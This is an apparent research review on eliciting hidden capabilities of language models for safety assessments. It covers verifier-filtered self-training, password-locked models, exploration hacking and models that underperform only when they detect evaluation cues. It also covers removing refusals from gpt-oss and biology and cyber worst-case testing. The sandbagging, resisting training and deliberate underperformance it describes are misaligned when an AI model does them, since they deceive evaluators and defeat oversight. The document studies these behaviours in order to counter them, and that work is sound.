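### What a large number of tries can prove

The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries, the number Yue and colleagues allowed. To account for lucky guesses, they removed the problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The original model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18 of 30 problems. They also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in school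 mathematics and to five of six from the AIME. These samples are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

The limited number of tries could also make the gain look larger than it is. Cai and colleagues calculate that failing 256 times in a row shows only that the chance of success on each try is probably below about 1.2%. A model with a 0.5% chance would fail all 256 tries about 28% of the time, but would usually succeed if given another 256. The original models might therefore have solved some of the 226 newly solved problems in a second run. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning makes this unlikely to explain the whole gain.

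No experiment can find a boundary on what a model can solve that holds for any number of tries. Without truncation, a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, including every correct solution, so with astronomically many tries it would solve everything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that 128 or 1,024 tries is a realistic number. For a safety assessment, the right number depends on how many answers an attacker could generate and check.

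A change in frequency also can't be assumed harmless. Suppose a task has ten steps and nobody can check the work until the end. A model that gets each step right once in 1,000 tries completes the task once in $10^{30}$ tries. If training raises its success rate on each step to one half, it completes the task about once in 1,024 tries. The training would have made a practically impossible task feasible only by making known solutions more frequent. Even on a single step, the difference matters to a user who can't recognise a right answer.

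### When the model selects its own training data

The reinforcement learning experiments had reliable verifiers. Lee and Liang's self-verification relies on the target model's own verdicts, and they tested it most thoroughly on Qwen3-4B. The table gives its scores on the 2026 AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition, averaged over ten runs:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
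| Original | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Trained on answers that passed a simple correctness check | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained on answers that passed all three stages of checking | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| Original, using the three-stage check during the test | 68.0% | 45.3% |

Both filters used five verdicts at each stage, so the extra gain in the third row came from either the different kinds of check or the larger total number of verdicts. The average gain across the two competitions was 8.4 points; the 16.7 points in Lee and Liang's summary is the sum of the two gains. The same method produced average gains of 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in programming.

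The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether training added new skills. There, the original model wrote up to eight answers to each test problem and checked them, which could take 168 calls to the model. The trained model did about as well with a single call. So training seems to have taught the model to do directly what it could already do by checking its work, and an evaluator with enough computing power could have found most of the improvement without training.

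When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on all its own answers, it did worse than the original model on both programming tests. With the best filter settings, it improved by 4.2 points on one test and 6.7 on the other. The unfiltered result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that training on unchecked programs helped all six of their models. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues searched for good sampling settings, whereas Lee and Liang used the same settings throughout. Nobody has run the two methods side by side, so an evaluator should expect the results of training on unfiltered outputs to depend on details such as sampling settings.

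The benefit also varied with model size. Qwen3-0.6B gained only about 3 points in mathematics, and its score on one set of expert-level questions fell slightly. Training raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 2.7 points, less than the 5.7 it gained by checking its answers during the test. Lee and Liang suggest that weak models may struggle to write or judge good answers, and that strong ones may already solve most of the practice questions.

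### How strict the filter should be

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, kept the training method fixed and varied the filter. They first trained Qwen3-14B on 111 complete video game projects, then had it write new ones from one-paragraph descriptions. A strict filter kept a project only if the game engine started it without errors. A lenient filter checked only that the engine could open the project and quit, which it can often do even when the code is broken. Of 888 projects, 887 passed the lenient filter and 73 the strict one.

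They then retrained the model on the original 111 projects plus the ones it had written and the filter had kept. The results below are for 25 tasks from types of game that the model had not practised:

| Training data | Projects that start without errors | Tasks solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| The 111 projects only | 8.8% | 84% |
| One round with the lenient filter | 8.6% | 84% |
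| One round with the strict filter | 13.6% | 88% |
| Two rounds with the strict filter | 30.9% | 100% |
| Three rounds with the strict filter | 42.2% | 100% |

The lenient and strict filters used the same number of self-written projects in the first round. About four-fifths of those that passed the lenient filter were broken, and the model learned nothing useful from them.

The starting model had failed four of the tasks in all 32 tries. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it would have needed 25 to 35 tries to match one try by the trained model, so these tasks were probably difficult for it rather than impossible. They also cite Strozzi (2026), who found that, on an artificial task with a perfect verifier, self-training without a teacher only brought out abilities the original model already had.

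Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of wrong answers more exactly with programming problems. They trained a smaller model on 1,300 of its own programs and varied the filter's *precision*, the share of kept programs that were correct. When every program was correct, the model gained 7.4 points on new problems. When half were correct it gained 3.6, and when a quarter were correct it gained 1.9. If $\pi$ is the precision, the gain is close to

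$$\text{gain}(\pi)\approx \pi\times\text{gain}(1).$$

A filter can also err by discarding good answers. When Zhou and colleagues discarded three-quarters of the correct programs and made up the shortfall from the rest, the score changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.6 points. An evaluator using rejection sampling should therefore reject any doubtful answer, as long as enough answers remain.

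The advice may be different for reinforcement learning. A filter that rejects a good answer leaves it out of the training set, but a reward system that marks it wrong trains the model to avoid it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, marking a quarter of the right answers as wrong reduced the share of correct programs during training from 70% to 61%. The share also fell on new problems, but that drop could have been due to chance.

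Zhou and colleagues found that drawing more programs per problem did not make up for a looser filter. They drew either 8 or 32 programs per problem and kept the same number for training in both cases. With the strict filter, which required a program to pass every test, drawing 32 instead of 8 added 1.6 points. With the looser filter, it made no detectable difference. The strict filter with 8 programs per problem beat the looser one with 32 by 1.8 points.

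That comparison overstates the strict filter's advantage, because the looser filter kept only programs that passed at least half the tests but not all of them, which excluded every fully correct program. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the looser filter keep fully correct programs too, and the strict filter's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 1.0. The strict filter with 8 attempts might therefore not beat this more ordinary filter with 32.

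### When checking is expensive

Starting a game or running a set of tests takes seconds. When only an expert can judge a skill, as in much hazardous work, it is tempting to use an easier check that covers part of what matters. The risk is that the model mostly learns to pass that check, as happened with the video games. The share of projects that both started and did what the description asked improved from 5.0% to 14.4% over the three rounds, according to an independent judge. But the share that started rose much faster, so the proportion of those projects that also matched their description fell from more than half to about a third.

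A second model can act as the judge, but its scores can be unreliable. Zhou and colleagues raised an automatic judge's art score by 80% just by replacing a game's plain rectangles with randomly chosen images. The target model's own judgments are least useful for recalled facts, where Song and colleagues found almost no gap between how well a model writes answers and how well it checks them.

An expert's time is better spent judging a few answers strictly. Zhou and colleagues got part of their first-round gain from only eight self-written projects, which raised the success rate from 8.8% to 11.3%. Given the strict filter's pass rate, finding eight took about a hundred attempts, which an expert could plausibly read. However, the model had also trained on 111 good examples from outside, which an evaluator of a dangerous skill may not have.

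Strictness matters even more when good answers are rare. In the earlier example with a 1% success rate, the verifier's mistakes left a training set that was only 16% correct. If Zhou and colleagues' rule holds at such low precision and in other subjects, which they did not test, the model would get about a sixth of the possible gain. At the same success rate, a very cautious expert might accept only 25% of the right answers and 0.1% of the wrong ones. Reviewing 10,000 attempts would then yield about 25 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a training set that is 72% correct, but someone would have to look at every attempt.

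If the score doesn't rise after self-training with a weak filter, the model may lack the skill, or the filter may have let through too many wrong answers. In the video game experiment, the lenient filter produced no gain, but the same model later improved almost fivefold with the strict one. An evaluator can check the filter by having an expert grade a random sample of the answers it kept. Fifty answers would be enough to tell whether the training set is mostly right or mostly wrong.

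## Experiments with skills hidden on purpose

If self-training raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, an evaluator doesn't know whether the model could have reached 60% or 90%. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by hiding a skill themselves. They measure how well a model performs, train it to conceal the skill, and check how much of the original score an elicitation method recovers.

The forum post *Password-locked models* proposed using such models to test evaluators' methods. If a safety plan depends on a model being too weak for some task, those methods should at least be able to reveal a skill that someone has locked away. The post claimed that prompting can miss a locked skill, reinforcement learning sometimes misses it, and supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations finds it.

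### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained a strong model to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. With $x$ for a task, the training set was

$$\{(x,\;y_{\text{weak}})\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{password}+x,\;y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

A locked model given the repeated-words problem and the password might write a correct program. Without the password, it would write the sort of program the weak model writes, perhaps one that returns "fig, pear". Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to distinguish the right password from other odd sentences.

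There were four main tasks:

| Task | Strong model | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key |

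Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the skills without the password. They used different problems for locking, unlocking and testing, so a model could not raise its score by memorising answers.

### One good answer is often enough

On tasks with long written answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a single letter is less informative than a full answer and easier to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. One program of several hundred tokens may carry as much.

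Donoway and colleagues would predict such a quick recovery for a latent skill. We know the skill in these experiments was latent, because the researchers hid it.

Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the model's hidden skills in the others. Unlocking also spread between programming and mathematics, even when each had its own password. An evaluator might therefore be able to reveal a dangerous skill by demonstrating a harmless one. But the model would have to be performing below its ability on the harmless task too, since otherwise the demonstrations would have nothing to correct.

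The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many answers were used. This makes Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 less reassuring, because their demonstrations came from an earlier Claude.

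On the task of explaining mistakes, training on GPT-4's answers left a large gap between the recovered score and the score with the password. Training on answers from the strong version of the same model, before it was locked, closed most of that gap. These were in effect the target model's own answers at full ability. Alemohammad and colleagues similarly found that a model's own text helped it more than a stronger model's text did. However, an evaluator facing a real hidden skill would not have the full-ability answers to train on.

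### Unlocking with the model's own answers

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested the case where an evaluator has no demonstrations but can tell good answers from bad ones. They ran 50 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the locked model attempted 640 problems once each without the password, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers.

Fine-tuning the locked model on its own outputs recovered most of its hidden skill at writing programs and explaining mistakes, provided that its initial answers were good enough. It worked less well for mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the subject that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

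The fixed size of the training set may have added to the difficulty. The method always kept 64 of the 640 answers, breaking ties at random. If 2% of the attempts succeeded, about 13 answers would be right, and the other 51 in the training set would be wrong. If 10% or more succeeded, all 64 could be right.

When expert iteration worked, it worked on problems the model had not yet solved. In a locked model, one learned rule holds back the answers to all the problems, so training on a few lucky successes can weaken that rule for all of them.

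The full procedure needs 32,000 graded attempts, which would take an expert more than 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

In the most extreme case, Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model so that it picked tokens from a fixed random distribution, whatever the problem. Reinforcement learning failed because the model never produced anything worth rewarding. A small number of good demonstrations still unlocked the same kind of model, only slightly more than usual. An evaluator who had relied on the model's own answers would have wrongly concluded that the skill was missing.

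A little outside training data can make up for a locked model's poor start in reinforcement learning. When Greenblatt and colleagues first trained a locked model on a few mediocre answers from Pythia-7B, reinforcement learning often reached high scores in fewer steps. They got the best results by stopping this initial training before the model's score on practice problems peaked. The mediocre answers gave the model enough successes to build on, although they could not teach it the hidden skill.

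Another experiment used a more detailed reward for programming, in which GPT-3.5 judged how good each program was. Scores rose faster at first but then fell, because the programs GPT-3.5 rated highest were not always correct.

### Training on weak answers

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on a few answers from the weak models they were imitating. These answers resemble what a locked model writes without its password, so this was close to training it on its own unfiltered outputs. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, although the training should have had no effect or reinforced the poor performance.

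The gain was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was largest after four times as many passes through the data. Training on a few weak answers also worked better than training on many. One possible explanation is that even a weak program contains many tokens that a good programmer would have written, so memorising it slightly strengthens the hidden behaviour.

Greenblatt and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their locks. They tried several ways to remove it and found a reliable one only for multiple-choice questions. For an evaluator, the flaw means that a small gain from unfiltered training can indicate a much larger hidden skill, and that the size of the gain is a poor guide to the size of the skill.

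### Harder locks

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of techniques in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They also made a lock that was harder to undo by using circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on programming tasks. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) summarise the study in *Exploration Hacking* as finding that fine-tuning was generally the most effective approach.

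Jang and colleagues hid skills in a different way, designed to resist reinforcement learning itself. In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. For example, it can appear unable to learn a task by never attempting a good answer.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, to underperform on tests of programming and biology, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore its scores. On a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, a model that was only told to do badly recovered within 100 training steps, while one trained to underperform still scored low after more than 500.

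### Why some rules resist training better

Jang and colleagues compared two rules for underperforming on four-option biology questions. After reinforcement learning, a model that had deliberately chosen wrong answers scored more than 50%, while one that had always chosen the shortest answer stayed at about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency, since reinforcement learning that compares a group of answers teaches the model nothing when they are all the same. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the shortest-answer model resisted better even when it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the wrong-answer model. If the answers were independent, all four in a group would follow the rule 41% of the time for the shortest-answer model ($0.8^4$) and 81% of the time for the wrong-answer model ($0.95^4$).

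*Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, an earlier paper on these experiments by Braun, Jang and colleagues, gives a better explanation. To choose a wrong answer on purpose, a model must first work out which answer is right, so training only has to change the last step. But a model can choose the shortest answer without using any biology. The shortest answer is also right on about a quarter of the questions, so reinforcement learning sometimes rewards the model for choosing it.

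Even so, the shortest-answer rule didn't always hold. With eight answers in each group, it failed in one run after roughly 500 steps.

### Holding back only during a test

A model that underperforms everywhere would be of little use, so Jang and colleagues also made models that underperformed only when they seemed to be under evaluation. In the programming experiment, the cue was a line of code that loads a tool often used for safety tests. The model passed about 65% of test cases without this line and about 20% with it. When the line was present, the model wrote programs that ran normally but contained subtle mistakes.

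How much of the hidden skill reinforcement learning recovered depended on how long the researchers had trained the model to withhold it. After 40 steps of that training, reinforcement learning recovered much of the skill. After 180 steps, the model's score with the cue present barely changed, although it still performed well without the cue.

This result seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues' success with expert iteration. Jang and colleagues point out that their models follow a deliberate strategy, while the earlier ones only imitated a weaker model. The training methods also differed, since Jang and colleagues used a single reinforcement learning algorithm throughout. A model that passes 20% of test cases may still write some fully correct programs, and training only on those, as in rejection sampling, might have recovered the hidden skill.

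In the biology experiment, the model could use a search tool, and its cue was a tag at the start of the question. When the tag was present, it searched for vague, unhelpful terms. Reinforcement learning made it search more often, but its accuracy fell. The reward included a bonus for using the tool, so the model could increase its reward without answering better. Rewarding signs of effort may produce more of those signs without improving skill.

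### Who wrote the answers that undid the lock

Supervised fine-tuning quickly reversed both of these locks. In programming, the model scored as well with the cue as without it after about 80 steps for the weaker lock and about 100 for the stronger one. In biology, accuracy with the tag rose from 80% to 98% in ten steps. This was an easier test than programming because the lock had hidden only a modest part of the model's performance.

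The programming answers came from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model than the target. Jang and colleagues had it attempt the practice problems and kept the half of its answers that passed the most tests, about 5,000 in all. This was not bootstrapping, because the target didn't generate its own training data. It also differed from ordinary distillation, because Qwen3-4B was not a larger, stronger model and the target only returned to a level it already reached without the cue.

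For the recovery in the biology experiment, Jang and colleagues used 2,560 examples of good tool use and added the tag to half of them. They don't say which model wrote these examples, but they had used the larger Qwen3-32B to write both good and bad examples when they built the lock. The experiment therefore can't count as evidence for self-generated data.

Jang and colleagues describe their programming test as optimistic. The small model came from the same family as the target and probably reasoned in a similar style. A helper that solved only 5% of the problems would have supplied far fewer good answers. The evaluators didn't need to know the cue, because Qwen3-4B ignored it, but their practice problems included it. An evaluator without examples of the situations in which a model holds back would have a harder task.

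Evaluators could also use self-generated data. They could have the locked model solve the problems without the cue, then train it to give the same answers when the cue is present. This would be a form of prompt-then-distill, and it would work only if they could find a situation where the model tried its best.

### A sandbagging model as its own teacher

*Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) considers how well training can prevent sandbagging. A model that sandbags is an unreliable source of training data. Training the model on all its answers reinforces the sandbagging. If the model judges its own answers, it can approve bad ones. An outside verifier can reject those, but it can't supply the good answers the model withholds.

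Demonstrations from other sources avoid this problem but may create a new one, because a model can often distinguish its own writing from other text. The probability it assigns to each token gives it a measure of how unlike its own writing a passage is. For example, if a model's own tokens average 1 bit of surprise and another writer's average 2, then after twenty tokens the other writer's text will be about 20 bits more surprising than the model's own would normally be.

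*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine tuning*, a write-up of ideas by Greenblatt, describes a possible problem for a developer who trains a model to imitate human answers on 1% of tasks and then uses it on the other 99%. During training, the model always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own. A model that could tell the difference might imitate people perfectly in training and still fail on purpose afterwards.

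With the repeated-words problem, the model would learn to predict each next token of a programmer's correct solution. But when it wrote the whole program itself, it would recognise the opening lines as its own and write code that returns the words in the wrong order. In everyday use, people could catch many such failures by checking a small share of the work. In a capability test, evaluators would see the failures but might take them as evidence that the model was safe.

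This can't happen when the answer is a single token, because the model hasn't yet written anything it could recognise. Multiple-choice questions are therefore safer in this respect, although Greenblatt and colleagues needed the most demonstrations for them.

There is also reason to be optimistic about demonstrations, because a model that sandbags has to do something extra, such as noticing the test and deciding to fail. If training can improve the model's predictions just by removing that step, a few examples may be enough, much as a few examples can remove refusals. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Jang and colleagues, text from other models did unlock the hidden skills. But neither team had trained its models to treat such text differently, so their results don't show what would happen if a model tried to do so.

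Evaluators could make it harder for the model to tell a person's text from its own by mixing the two. They could let the model write part of an answer, take the next part from a person's work, and keep switching at irregular points, so that the model could no longer use the earlier text to predict whether the next token would come from a person. They could also compare how well the model predicts good answers with how well it writes them. If it assigns high probability to each step of a correct program but never writes one, it may be holding back.

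Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own text, but exploration becomes a problem again. To address this, people could suggest an approach, check that the model attempts it competently, and write replacement steps when it doesn't. This requires someone who can recognize a competent attempt. Greenblatt and colleagues' method, which follows a few mediocre demonstrations with reinforcement learning, is a less demanding version of the same idea.

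Some checks need no new answers. Jang and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of their locked programming model. Such changes normally make a model worse, but this model's score rose for a while when the cue was present, as though the noise had damaged the lock before the skill. The biology model showed no such rise, but its score collapsed at a lower noise level with the tag than without it, which is a less direct sign of the same thing.

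### How artificial locks differ from natural ones

Jang and colleagues had trained their models to resist reinforcement learning, so they also tested whether leading models of the time would resist it without being taught to. They gave these models a virology test, along with information that the models were undergoing reinforcement learning. When the opening instructions contained this information, almost no answers showed a deliberate attempt to avoid being trained. When twelve models had to find it in files, the share of answers showing such an attempt was 17.9% with the least detailed files and 23.3% with the most detailed.

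They conclude that these models lacked a natural tendency towards exploration hacking. That seems too strong as a claim about every model, since Claude Sonnet 4 did it in 80% of trials with the least detailed files. But another language model judged the answers, and no reinforcement learning took place, so the results don't show that any of these models could have kept up the behaviour through thousands of training steps.

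Artificial locks are probably easier to find and break than real ones. The written reasoning of Jang and colleagues' models usually included a plan to fail, and a second model could reliably detect them. Greenblatt and colleagues' locks depend on a simple condition, the presence of a password, while a model outside these experiments might underperform for reasons that vary with the context.

The way researchers make a lock can also affect how much data it takes to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the functions and the lock together needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, though the total was still small.

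Two features of the main experiments probably made unlocking easier than it would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, so even the poor answers contained some useful signal for reinforcement learning. They had also trained most of the strong models specifically on the task before hiding the skill. When a skill is hidden naturally, the model may never have been trained specifically on it, and good answers may be much less prominent among its possible outputs.

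Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about skills that a model unintentionally fails to show. A sandbagging model may already be able to produce a good answer, so training may only have to get it to do so. A model that has never combined the abilities a task requires may need many more examples, and one demonstration might have no effect.

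Researchers also can't hide a skill on purpose unless they can already elicit it, because they need a measured score to compare the recovered performance against. An elicitation method that recovers every skill hidden this way could still miss a skill that nobody has yet seen the model use.

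## Assessments in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

In a real safety assessment nobody has hidden the skill, so evaluators have no earlier score to show how much an elicitation method has missed. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 as it prepared to release gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model themselves to estimate the worst that someone could do with it.

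They treated this as two separate jobs: stopping the model from refusing, and making it better at biology or at breaking into computers.

### Removing refusals

To remove refusals, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model was learning from its own answers, but it was rewarded for complying whether or not those answers were correct, so this stage probably taught it very little biology.

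Retraining could still change a score completely. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, which is a spurious failure in METR's terms. The retrained model did better than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

### Adding skill in biology

For the biology run, Wallace and colleagues again used reinforcement learning, this time to train gpt-oss to answer questions with a web browser. The questions came from public biology test sets and OpenAI's own collections, including one it had built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. They also used the training data for Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports.

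In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Wallace and colleagues therefore also trained it to find errors that o3, a stronger OpenAI model, had put into existing protocols.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that three outside reviewers of the plan, METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them. The changes included more training data on protocols and a new test built from procedures that were not available online.

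The final model compared with human experts as follows:

| Test | Expert scores | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher baseline | Below both |
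| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The model card describes the 54% as a consensus of experts, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The model scored below both the 54% and the median expert, so the discrepancy makes little difference here.

Compared with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, the fine-tuned model was one point better on the multiple-choice questions and worse on the other three tests. On four further tests that SecureBio ran, it scored about the same as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could meaningfully help novices to create known threats. The comparison with o3 contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

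Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. The model stopped declining questions and got better at looking things up, neither of which is biological skill in the ordinary sense. A gap remained on protocols, a known weakness that they had targeted with extra training.

Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at each question didn't raise the scores, perhaps because the model tended to repeat the same mistakes.

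### Adding skill in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity run used 264 practice exercises from public competitions. Wallace and colleagues then tested the model on professional-level exercises kept out of training. It seemed to improve slightly, but the gain was small enough to be chance, and the result was three points below o3's, according to the model card. The researchers also built five small simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps. No model completed any of these networks unaided.

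Fine-tuning had less hidden capability to bring out in cybersecurity than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused these exercises, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score. OpenAI had also trained it extensively on this sort of work before the study. Browsing rarely helped. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

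More attempts did help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted the model's results to the curve

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one try and $\alpha$ allows for tries that resemble each other. When $\alpha=1$, this is the formula for independent tries. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set.

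If $p$ were 20%, seven independent tries would be enough to pass 75%. For the answer to be 367 instead, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.31, making 367 real tries equivalent to only about six independent ones. Some of this difference may arise because the exercises vary in difficulty, since extra tries don't help on an exercise that the model can't do at all. Hundreds of tries may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

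### Whose answers gpt-oss trained on

The study was not designed to test self-generated data, but several parts of it used such data.

| Part of the study | Who wrote the answers used for training | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | gpt-oss | Unsafe requests and a reward for complying |
| Biology | gpt-oss | Expert question sets, web pages, and protocols with errors added by o3 |
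| Cybersecurity, reinforcement learning | gpt-oss | 264 exercises with known solutions |
| Cybersecurity, supervised fine-tuning | An internal model that preceded o3 | The successful solutions themselves |
| The same solutions, reworded | gpt-oss, restating the other model's work | The content of the solutions |

In the biology run, gpt-oss wrote its own practice answers, but much of the expertise was in the questions and rewards. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the data sets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The result is therefore an estimate of what a well-equipped group could do, and it doesn't show what gpt-oss would have gained from its own answers alone.

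The last row of the table shows the results when Wallace and colleagues trained a model on a stronger model's solutions, both as written and reworded by the model being trained. Neither version led to any improvement. This bears on why a model's own text helped it more than a stronger model's did in the experiments by Alemohammad and colleagues and by Greenblatt and colleagues. If style were the obstacle, the reworded solutions should have helped more than the originals.

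That is weak evidence against the idea. The original solutions didn't help either, so there may have been nothing for the rewording to improve. The training set also contained only successful attempts, and a model that gives up too early may not learn to persist from examples where the first approach worked. None of the runs used supervised fine-tuning on solutions gpt-oss had found itself, which would be the most relevant experiment for an evaluator interested in self-generated data.

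Wallace and colleagues list other reasons why they may have underestimated the model. Their training sets were small, and the software around the model was simple. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, but many harmful abilities depend on knowledge, which the model might learn better from more training on ordinary text.

### Developer assessments in 2026

Few developers have published tests like this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have had one before release, but Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, also tested its Inkling model this way before releasing the weights in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities, alongside internal tests and tests by four outside organisations.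 The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also mentions versions of the model with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate latent capability in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The card doesn't explain how the company made these versions or how much their scores changed.

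OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied partly on comparisons with models that were already public. Such comparisons can justify each release even as the danger gradually rises. If every new model is only two points better than the last, ten releases add twenty points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning should be a necessary step before any open-weight release.

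Outside assessors now often receive a helpful-only version of models that stay on the company's own servers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers one such version, with no biological safeguards, and several more restricted ones. All the versions shared the same underlying model, so comparing them shows what the safeguards blocked, but not what the model could do after further training in biology.

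In June 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training for biological research. It did better than the regular model on useful biology tasks, and it met OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry but not the next one, Critical. OpenAI trained it as a research tool rather than to find a worst case, but the result shows that such training can still help a leading model. That is a reason not to treat a helpful-only model's score as the highest the model could reach.

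The 2025 scores are also out of date as a guide to what current models can do. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and had written working attacks without human guidance. The gpt-oss study is still useful for its method and for showing where the gains came from.

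### A computer can check a security exercise

Many security competitions use exercises called "capture the flag". The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a program or a system, and anyone who produces the flag has solved the exercise. A computer can check a submitted flag instantly, so an evaluator can run thousands of attempts and keep the successful ones without asking an expert.

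In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a programming model, only on its own successes, with no hints and no answers from a stronger model. They split 90 exercises from a competition for high school students into 54 for practice and 36 for testing. The model attempted each practice exercise once and succeeded on 33. After five training passes through those 33 successful attempts, it did better on the test exercises at every number of tries they measured.

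Training for longer was less helpful. After ten passes, the model solved more of the practice exercises on the first try, but with many tries it solved fewer exercises in both sets because its attempts had become too similar. Yue and colleagues found the same trade-off in mathematics.

On a small budget, however, having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt worked better than self-training. Wei and colleagues allowed each method eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. The original model solved 58% of the test exercises on one try. Rewriting the instructions gave the best result, raising that score by more than 40% in relative terms, though this method gets several tries at each exercise. An evaluator who only fine-tuned the model would have missed this cheaper way to raise its score.

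It is a little surprising that 33 examples helped Qwen when 264 exercises did so little for gpt-oss. The test exercises for gpt-oss were much harder, and it had already had extensive training of a similar kind, so a short round of training probably had less to bring out.

The automatic check also works better in practice exercises than against real targets. Wei and colleagues distinguish systems that an attacker can reset from those that remember earlier attempts. Someone analysing a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, but a website may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. To collect successful attempts against such a website, an attacker would first have to build a copy of it, and the quality of the training would depend on how closely the copy matched the original.

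### A protocol needs an experiment or an expert

Unlike a capture-the-flag challenge, a laboratory protocol has no flag to confirm success, so someone has to carry it out or an expert has to judge whether it works. If each experiment took three days, testing 54 protocols one after another would take 162 days. A failure might also be due to the person at the bench rather than the protocol.

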